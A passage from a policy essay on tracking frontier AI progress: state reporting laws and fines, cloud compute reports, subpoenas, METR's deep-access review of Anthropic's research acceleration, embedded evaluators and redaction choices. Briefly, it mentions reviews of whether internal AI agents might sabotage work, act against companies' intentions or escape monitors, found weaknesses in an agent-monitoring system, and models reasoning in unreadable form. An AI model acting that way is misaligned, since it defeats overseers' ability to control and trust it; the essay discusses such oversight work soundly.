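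New York's office has more freedom than the others. Section 1429 of the Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Its annual report can also include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could therefore try, without a new law, to require developers to report training compute, a list of internal models and a few standard test scores, and to publish industry totals. Developers might argue in court that the pace of progress is not a safety matter, but that would be awkward for companies that have publicly called for a slowdown.

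### What a false report costs

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that files no report or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Anthropic spent $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine alone wouldn't deter a company with a strong reason to lie, though a public lawsuit by an attorney general might.

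In California and New York, these penalties apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still report incidents, but neither law sets a civil penalty for failing to do so. New York can also charge large developers $1,000 a day for false information in their required disclosure statements, which cover matters such as ownership and contact details. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to a request for information. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

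The state laws excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Forecasters should want this exception, because a developer can only estimate how much AI is speeding up its research, and if it could be fined for a wrong estimate, its lawyers would make the answer as vague as possible. Developers do have records of their compute use and test scores, so a rule could require exact figures for those, with no exception for careless errors, and honest ranges for everything else.

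### Reports from cloud providers

A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer knows roughly how many the developer uses. Reports from cloud providers would give a regulator a second account of the developer's compute, from a company with less reason to disguise it.

The 2023 order required anyone who owned or acquired a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. It also directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024, along with a duty to verify foreign customers' identities, but hadn't finalised it when Trump revoked the order.

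Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the threshold for clusters in the September proposal as 10^20 operations a second, with fast connections between the machines. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. An American cluster the size of Huawei's site at Horinger, with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, would have been just below the threshold, although at 40% utilisation it could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days. A developer could also rent 40,000 chips from each of three providers and use 120,000 in total without any of the clusters reaching the threshold. It would therefore be better for each provider to report its biggest customers and for the regulator to add up each customer's total across providers.

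Even then, cloud reports have limits. Google and Meta own much of the hardware they train on, so no independent cloud provider can report on it. A provider also can't easily tell whether a customer is training a model, running experiments or serving its own users unless it inspects the work, which customers would have good reason to resist. The reports would mostly help the regulator check the total compute a developer declares. If that total is half what the developer's cloud providers report, the regulator can ask about the difference.

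### Subpoenas and whistleblowers

Governments can also demand information after something has gone wrong. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed the two companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

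A subpoena can reach emails and original test results, which no reporting law so far requires companies to hand over. These records can show what a company knew, when it knew it, and whether its public statements matched. But the FTC's authority concerns unfair or deceptive business practices, so its requests have to serve that kind of case, and it has no particular reason to collect the same measurements from every developer each quarter. An investigator also has to know roughly what to ask for, which is difficult when the important fact is the existence of a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

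Congressional committees have wider power. They can demand documents and testimony on almost any subject on which Congress could legislate, which clearly includes the speed of AI research. A committee could ask every frontier developer for the same five years of compute and benchmark data, which would give forecasters a baseline that no current law provides. This could expose trade secrets, because committees can publish what they receive and a company can't refuse a demand on grounds of trade secrecy alone. To avoid that harm, a committee would have to agree on confidentiality before it opened the files. A single subpoena also wouldn't keep the figures up to date.

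Employees often know things that neither a report nor a subpoena would reveal. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. A materially false report is a violation, so this protection also helps deter false reports. If an employee shows that their disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois has similar protections, while New York's Act has none of its own.

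The special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover an engineer who works on training and notices that the company has understated its compute, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of the law. But where no law requires a company to disclose how fast its research is moving, an employee who reveals that the pace has doubled isn't reporting a violation. Requiring companies to report a fact therefore also gives employees legal protection when they correct a false figure.

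### Objections

The burden of reporting, the most common objection, looks small for the companies concerned. There are only a handful of them, they already have the compute figures for their own budgets, and the 2024 proposal would have let a company with nothing new to report confirm that. Duplication is a fairer complaint, because one accident could require separate reports to three states and the EU on different deadlines. The state laws partly address this by letting a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead, if the state accepts it as equally strict, but no such federal rule exists yet.

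Large firms may also capture the rules, shaping them to suit themselves and keep out competitors. The $500 million revenue test exempts newcomers from the more expensive duties, so the rules are unlikely to keep competitors out. It is more plausible that large developers will shape the rules to suit themselves, because they have the staff to comment on every draft and know better than legislators which definitions will exclude them. Mistakes in a definition are also difficult to correct once three states have adopted it for consistency. Annual reviews such as California's help only if legislators act on them.

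Some critics dispute the government's authority to require reports. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, argued that the 2023 order stretched the Defense Production Act far beyond its purpose of supplying the military and handling production crises. The next president can also revoke a duty based on an executive order, as happened with this one. The state laws face a threat from the federal government. A 2025 order (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025) directs officials to identify state AI laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department has intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

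The constitutional argument is stronger against some reporting requirements than others. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because that forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects, and a required essay on catastrophic risk might meet the same objection. But a figure for training compute is a plain fact about a product, and sending it confidentially to a regulator is not much like being forced to speak in public. Requirements to report the numbers that forecasters want are therefore probably the easiest to defend in court.

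Leaks are a more serious problem. A file containing every leading developer's compute, plans and internal test scores would be very valuable to a rival or a foreign intelligence service, and each additional agency that holds a copy is another place it could be stolen from. New York's office can pass reports to other government bodies at its discretion and "may consider" the risk to trade secrets when it does so, whereas California's officials must "strongly consider" it. The best response is to collect less information. A regulator tracking the pace of AI needs to know a model's compute to within perhaps 20%, but doesn't need to know the training method.

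The hardest objection to answer is that companies may stop measuring what they would have to report. The state laws require a summary of "any" assessment of internal risk, so a developer that carries out fewer assessments has less to report. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses those risks, and can be fined for ignoring it, but it writes the framework itself and can promise very little. Mulani and Whittlestone's idea of limiting how officials may use the results would weaken the incentive to measure less, but not remove it. Legislators can do more by requiring reports of measurements that companies need for their own work. No developer will stop metering its chips or tracking the loss of a model that costs tens of millions of dollars to train. For tests that a company could do without, such as those for dangerous abilities, the law has to name the test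 and require it on a schedule, whatever the developer expects to find.

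## Sending outside reviewers into the companies

Reporting rules suit figures that a developer already records and a regulator knows to ask for. But to measure the effect of AI on a developer's own research, someone has to judge it from many partial records, some of which an outsider wouldn't know existed. In a deep-access review, people from outside the company make this judgment with access to its internal data, documents and staff.

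METR sent reviewers into Anthropic in the late summer and autumn of 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

### How the review worked

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon end it. Its staff worked on this for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people, so the review took roughly half a year of one person's work. METR used the free tokens Anthropic gave it mostly to analyse data.

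Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic handed over. Most of it helps to test one possible explanation for faster progress.

| Data from Anthropic | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and index scores for internal models, with sample tasks | Whether capability is growing faster |
| Algorithmic efficiency over time | Whether better methods explain the growth |
| Training compute in each area | Whether more computing explains it |
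| Headcount, and which staff made which advances | Whether hiring explains it |
| Spending on AI agents, code output and staff surveys | How much researchers use AI and how much they think it helps |
| Documents on research that AI did by itself | Whether AI is assisting researchers or replacing them |
| Internal analyses and forecasts | What the company itself believes |

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide but predefined set of topics that left out the most sensitive ones. Interviews can show why a trend in the figures occurred. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but with AI they now tried far more of them. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

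Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data and commented on its analysis. METR believed they knew more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. METR could hardly have understood so much in 11 weeks without them, but it therefore learned what the data meant largely from the company it was assessing.

In a small number of cases, Anthropic refused to share relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Midway through the review, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR did not test the unreleased models itself. According to Brinsa, it neither asked to nor was given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

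### How METR arrived at a factor of two

The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR needed a score and a date for each model. For models that Anthropic never released, the date when most employees could first use them put them on the same timeline as the public ones. METR then compared two rates of growth:

acceleration = index points gained per year since October 2025 / index points gained per year before

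The estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it, according to METR's report, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The ratio depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. Suppose scores rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and 28.5 a year afterwards, which gives a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier scores were inaccurate and the true earlier rate was 20, the same recent growth gives only 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the gap, it suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier figures were too low, the 1.9 would be too high.

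The confidence interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score. The index depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave acceleration factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A factor of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the index alone can't show that the pace of progress has doubled.

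METR's overall judgement therefore also rests on other evidence, including interviews and internal records of research progress. Most of the staff on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though some of the team disagreed. Those who reached this conclusion would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They had not expected this result. METR's summary, reprinted in German on uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, explains that a marked acceleration would have been surprising because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute. The reviewers are more credible because they changed their minds after seeing the data, but the public can't see most of the evidence that persuaded them.

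METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI. It thought other factors played a large part in late 2025, before AI's share grew. Even if the 80% is right, the size of AI's contribution depends heavily on how much the pace has increased. If the pace has doubled, AI is adding 0.8 times the old rate, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without it. If the pace is 1.3 times the old rate, AI is adding only about a quarter of the old rate, and if it is 3 times, AI is adding 1.6 times the old rate. METR also called the 80% substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

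The staff's average claim of being 12 times as productive came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service, in which people voted with emoji. Infobae notes that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering. METR also found that AI mostly assists people and can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

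METR listed reasons its estimate might be too high or too low. It could be too low if the most recent signs of even faster growth turn out to be real, or if AI takes over more research tasks. The index has also sometimes understated the practical effect of a new model. Anthropic's Model 2, which it finished training in July and kept for internal use, may be an example. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, about a month of progress, although Anthropic described it as a noticeable improvement for internal work. Mowshowitz guesses that the company hadn't bothered to give it a wide range of general skills.

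The estimate could be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The possibility that progress was unusually slow in 2023 to 2025 seems the most serious of these concerns, because it could make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration.

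The finding that no bottleneck would stop progress in the next 12 months is weaker. METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its final view. A four-week review might have reported one of the earlier views as its conclusion.

### What the redactions cost

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and did so to avoid helping rivals. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions.

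METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The items it couldn't discuss include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public version also has no separate figures for each stage of training. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

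Readers can still see and dispute the calculation based on the index, but they can't check the 80%, the claim that no bottleneck is near, or how METR got from an index estimate between 1.1 and 2.9 to a judgement of about 2.

METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. A second team with the same access might have settled on 1.3. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the part it could publish, and that may be so. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

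The right to disclose redactions was still valuable. Without it, readers would have seen a short report based mainly on one index, and might reasonably have thought that METR had little else. But the right has limits, because METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what it had agreed to hide. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants members to see the full report. At least one public body would then have the evidence as well as the conclusions.

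METR's companion review compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company's regular assessment of the dangers from its own models. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, a finding it could not have made without access to the private version.

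"Less than two" was accurate, but a reader would probably not have guessed that the figure was 1.97. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned this in November. By then, based on the training dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more models after Model 2.

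### Earlier reviews

METR had reviewed Anthropic's documents before, starting with a 2025 pilot report on the risk that Claude models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge each removal. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR said it thought the redactions were justified on balance. It also admitted that its practices at the time would not have been adequate against a developer that tried to game the review.

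Redaction mattered little in the larger review that followed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May, assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against the companies' intentions. It looked at what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. METR tested internal models and could read their written reasoning, and it wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR said the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

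Those terms gave the companies about as much formal power over the evidence as Anthropic had in November, yet much less was left out. The difference is probably due to the subject. Unlike a description of how an agent might escape its monitors, a breakdown of what sped up Anthropic's research might help a rival train a better model. A regulator planning such reviews should therefore expect to publish far more about safety practices than about the causes of progress, regardless of the agreement's terms.

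The other review from May 2026 checked an argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which had assessed the risk from automated research partly by asking staff about their use of the company's models. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had only 16 respondents, so each answer made up more than 6% of the total, and the count of the answers contained a mistake. Even a unanimous result from so few people is weak evidence. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees said that a model could do their job, up to about 17% of all employees might still think so, at 95% confidence.

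METR also criticized the survey's questions as too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR found roughly this situation at Anthropic, where people were still in charge of the research and progress was about twice as fast.

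This review required some access, though less than the November one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the February report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, including the survey, its research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. Someone with only the published report could have criticized the sample size, but would have had much more trouble finding an error in the count.

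### Reviewers who stay

These reviews were all temporary, and a developer can change a great deal in the months between them. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

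Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

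METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, has the lowest. OpenAI signed its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms for Apollo, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months.

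| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first level (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second level | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Anthropic, third level (METR) | Like an employee's | Similar to the second level |
| OpenAI pilot (Apollo) | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

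The November assessment was a separate arrangement that began earlier, as McCandlish explained in the post that ETV Bharat carried. METR's terms as a permanent evaluator look better. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the November assessment, but under the new terms it can require only narrowly defined redactions, in categories such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. An estimate of algorithmic progress doesn't obviously belong in any of these categories. If METR repeats its assessment under the new terms, the public may see much more of the evidence, unless Anthropic interprets the categories broadly. METR can dispute a redaction publicly, but it can't reveal the redacted text to prove its point.

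Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a training run rewarded deceptive behaviour, and Apollo couldn't access the relevant records, OpenAI could decline to confirm the account. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also removes much of the value of interviews, which is learning what employees know but nobody wrote down. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

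Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements and thinks well of the four groups, but says the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised on 12 September. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a weaker promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results. A company could apparently satisfy it with a narrow review by a group of its own choosing that needs permission to publish anything.

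### How independent the reviewers are

Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators station in large banks, and Anthropic has repeated the comparison. Critics have used the comparison against the company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures refined over decades. Employee-level access also gives the six reviewers as many documents to read as an employee has, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the type of oversight people had been asking for.

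Krell is right about the numbers, but the objection applies more to some tasks than others. The November assessment needed fewer than three people to answer a few specific questions. Two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, took three weeks to find several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Small teams can do focused work like this well, but they can't assure the public that nothing else is wrong, which is closer to a bank examiner's job.

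The bigger difference is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they can order it to change its behaviour. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings about a particular bank confidential, but the public can tolerate this because the examiners have the power to act on what they find. METR has no such power and depends on what it can publish for its influence, so redaction weakens an AI evaluator much more than confidentiality weakens a bank examiner.

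Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close, such as having lived with or dated people at the company, would normally have to withdraw from an audit. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, and received an offer but turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. US law is stricter with senior bank examiners, who generally can't work for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the regulator.

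These ties don't seem to have made METR lenient. It said publicly that Anthropic's February report didn't support its conclusion, and that the August report understated the acceleration. Stricter rules could also backfire. Few people understand frontier AI well enough to review it, and many of them know each other, so a rule that excluded everyone with friends at an AI company might leave a regulator with reviewers who couldn't follow the evidence.

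Who chooses the reviewers may affect their independence more than their personal connections do. Experts told Reuters, in a story carried by CNA, that they worried about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. Both companies had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible during the talks. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team works on Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices and needs the company's permission to be there. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors, can also request an outside review, but hadn't done so by the time of the August report.

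In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went further and outlined legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier developers. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law could remove the developer's power to end a review. It would do little about the other problems if the developer still picked the reviewers and decided what they could see. A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified groups, assign them to companies, rotate them every few years and pay them from a levy on the developers. Rotation would lose some of what reviewers had learned, because METR's view of the bottlenecks kept changing over 11 weeks, even with help from two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers, and a new team would have to start again. Overlapping the old and new teams for a few months would reduce that loss and give the public a second opinion from people who had seen the same evidence.

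## Deciding what to withhold, and from whom

Reviewers inside an AI company learn facts that rivals would like to know, and many of these facts also bear on how dangerous the company's work is. Someone familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters, in a story CNA carried, that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. Someone has to decide fact by fact what to release, because withholding all confidential information would hide much of what the public needs and publishing all of it would help rivals and thieves.

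### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. A description of a training method can help a rival catch up and may speed up the whole field. Details of where a company stores a model's weights and which staff can access them help thieves. A list of tricks that got past a model's safeguards helps people who want to misuse the model. Other facts, such as the price a company pays for chips, are ordinary business secrets. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that when Anthropic took in METR's team in October 2026, it said that some of its safety information could be useful to malicious actors and that some, including details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive.

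A company may also want to hide a dangerous result, keep legislators from acting on it, or protect its share price. It will rarely admit to these motives. It can instead say it is withholding the information from competitors, because almost any fact about a frontier model is of some use to them.

Outsiders can infer something about why a company withholds a fact from whether it will show the fact to someone who must keep it secret. Rivals gain little from a figure shared confidentially with one regulator, so a company mainly worried about rivals should usually agree to share it. A company worried about regulation has at least as much reason to withhold the figure from the regulator as from the public. Anthropic did fairly well by this standard in METR's November assessment, since Mowshowitz notes that METR got most of the data it requested. The few items Anthropic wouldn't show even to METR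 are harder to judge, because it could have withheld them for fear of theft or for a worse reason.

A second check is whether the company discloses bad news as readily as good news. Suppose it publishes the share of its compute that goes to safety in a year when the share rises, then calls the figure a trade secret the next year, when the share falls. The figure is no more useful to rivals than before, so the company probably has another reason for withholding it. Companies could avoid this suspicion by committing in advance to publish a set list of figures, whatever the results.

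It also matters whether readers could reach the same conclusion without the missing material. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the public version left out, including details of the checklist that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of it affected METR's conclusions. But in November 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A company that removes the main evidence should have to give a more specific reason than one that removes background, though Anthropic's redactions don't prove a bad motive.

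These checks work only if someone knows that information is missing. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, for example, had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave out the unpublished evidence behind the report. A rule that covers only redactions would encourage companies to leave evidence out rather than redact it. The rule should also require them to list the unpublished evidence behind each conclusion.

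Companies withhold some information for legal reasons. When OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, but thought that US securities law might prevent it. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period, when companies limit what they say, until 14 December. Investors can also sue if a company's S-1 leaves out something important, so a loss curve released just after the listing might lead them to ask why it wasn't in the filing. The legal risk is real, but withholding information because of it protects only the company. The law also can't have ruled out publication entirely, because Anthropic published its curve on 4 December, ten days before the quiet period was due to end.

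### Splitting a document into facts

Courts already decide confidentiality item by item. In a copyright lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, the *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) let the parties redact one number from the settlement agreement, which was how many authors would have to opt out before Anthropic could cancel it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) likewise considered five of Anthropic's redactions one by one, including whether the stated reason fitted.

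The same approach works for a single sentence. Suppose an internal report contains the line "In June, a new way of filtering data cut the compute needed for this level of capability to a third." A reader learns from it that efficiency rose, that it tripled, that this happened in June, and that better filtering was the cause. A forecaster needs the first two facts and would like the third. Only the last would help a rival decide what to try. If the company redacts the whole sentence to protect that fact, it also withholds the three that are useful for forecasting.

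Whoever decides what to withhold should ask, for each fact, what a regulator or forecaster would do differently if they knew it, and what a rival's researchers would do differently the following week. Many facts would interest a rival without changing its plans, and a rival's interest alone doesn't justify secrecy. A fact that is useful to monitors and of little use to rivals should be public. A fact that is very useful to both should go to regulators and reviewers in confidence, and one that only rivals would use can stay inside the company. Facts that would help a thief or an attacker need the same protection as facts that would help a rival.

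The table applies this to four items that companies and reviewers have argued about.

| Item | For the public | For regulators and reviewers, in confidence | Kept inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration estimate | The estimate, its range and what it measures | The evidence, with a breakdown by stage of training | How the methods work |
| Loss curve | Loss for each model, with dates | Loss plotted against compute | The training data |
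| Compute schedule | Total compute used in past years | Size and date of each planned training run | Security arrangements at each site |
| Technique behind an efficiency gain | The combined gain from all techniques | The size and general type of each large gain | The technique itself |

Legislators can use an acceleration estimate to judge how much time they have. Rivals would learn little from it, since they already know from their own staff that AI is useful for AI research, though a high figure might persuade them to spend more on it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to state precisely its own estimate and those of key individuals. Ideally, Anthropic would also explain the reasoning, even if it had to redact some of the evidence.

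A loss curve is more sensitive information when it is plotted against compute than against time. Both versions show how far a company has got, but the compute version also shows how efficiently the company trains, and a rival can compare it point by point with its own curve.

Of the four items, only the compute schedule is about the future, so it could give a regulator months of warning. Rivals could also use it to time their own launches, and thieves could use it to learn when a new set of weights will exist. Investors would be interested too, and Anthropic has been careful about what it tells them. It disclosed in its S-1 that it had delayed a training run, but Mowshowitz quotes the filing as warning that the company's call for a slower pace "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

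Monitors need to know how large an efficiency gain was, whether more gains of the same kind are likely, and whether the technique behind it makes models harder to oversee. They rarely need to know how the technique works. For example, a new design might let models reason in a form that people can't read, which would defeat monitoring that relies on written reasoning. Regulators should learn about such a change immediately, even if they never see the code.

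### When a total gives its cause away

A company can often publish a total safely because many causes could have produced it. If effective compute grew 24-fold in a year, training compute might have grown fourfold and efficiency sixfold, or compute eightfold and efficiency threefold. But if satellite images and spending figures show that compute grew fourfold, anyone can divide 24 by 4 to get the efficiency gain. The company has then unintentionally revealed the size of that gain, but not the methods behind it, since dozens of small improvements could combine to produce a sixfold gain.

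The total reveals more to rivals when a gain has one main cause and they know when it took effect. Steady growth of sixfold a year is about 16% a month. If a company published its efficiency every month and the figure suddenly doubled, rivals would look at whom it had just hired and what data it had just licensed. An annual figure would show a gain of about tenfold instead of sixfold, so forecasters would still see that something unusual had happened, but it would not show when.

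Publishing a percentage reveals less than publishing a total. Anthropic could publish the share of its research compute that went to safety without disclosing how much compute it had. But Anthropic cautioned that the share is hard to interpret by itself because safety research generally needs less compute than training large models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

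Industry-wide totals, which Chan and colleagues suggested for the breakdown of compute, give companies limited protection because there are so few of them. If four developers used 10 units of compute in total, one that used 4 knows that the other three used 6. If public evidence suggests that two of those used about 2.5 and 2, it can estimate that the last used about 1.5. Rounding the total, publishing a range or including more companies would help.

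Facts that are harmless separately can also become sensitive when someone collects them. In the authors' lawsuit, the judge sealed the full list of books covered by the settlement because it put the information in one place, even though much or all of it was already public. The judge worried that people could use the list to send authors misleading mass messages before the settlement was approved, and this reasoning applied only until approval. A regulator's file could pose a similar problem if it combined data centre locations, the developers using them and the dates of training runs. Before releasing anything, an official should therefore read the remaining facts together, alongside what is already public.

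Even a denial can reveal confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model. If METR denied testing three companies' models and declined to comment on a fourth, listeners could guess that it had tested the fourth company's model. METR therefore gives its staff standard replies to sensitive questions, which stay the same whatever the truth is.

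### Ways to share part of the information

Regulators and companies have many options between publishing a fact and keeping it secret.

| Instrument | Who sees the information | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Everyone | Facts of little use to rivals | Nobody can reverse it |
| Delayed publication | Everyone, later | Trends and past training runs | Too late to serve as a warning |
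| Summary | Everyone, in less detail | Conclusions | Readers can't check it |
| Tiered disclosure | Different groups, in different detail | Most of the figures in this field | Someone has to set the tiers and enforce them |
| Reading room | Approved readers, who can't take copies | Large datasets and long reports | Readers can remember a short idea |
| Confidentiality agreement | People who sign | Outside reviewers | It silences people who know a lot |
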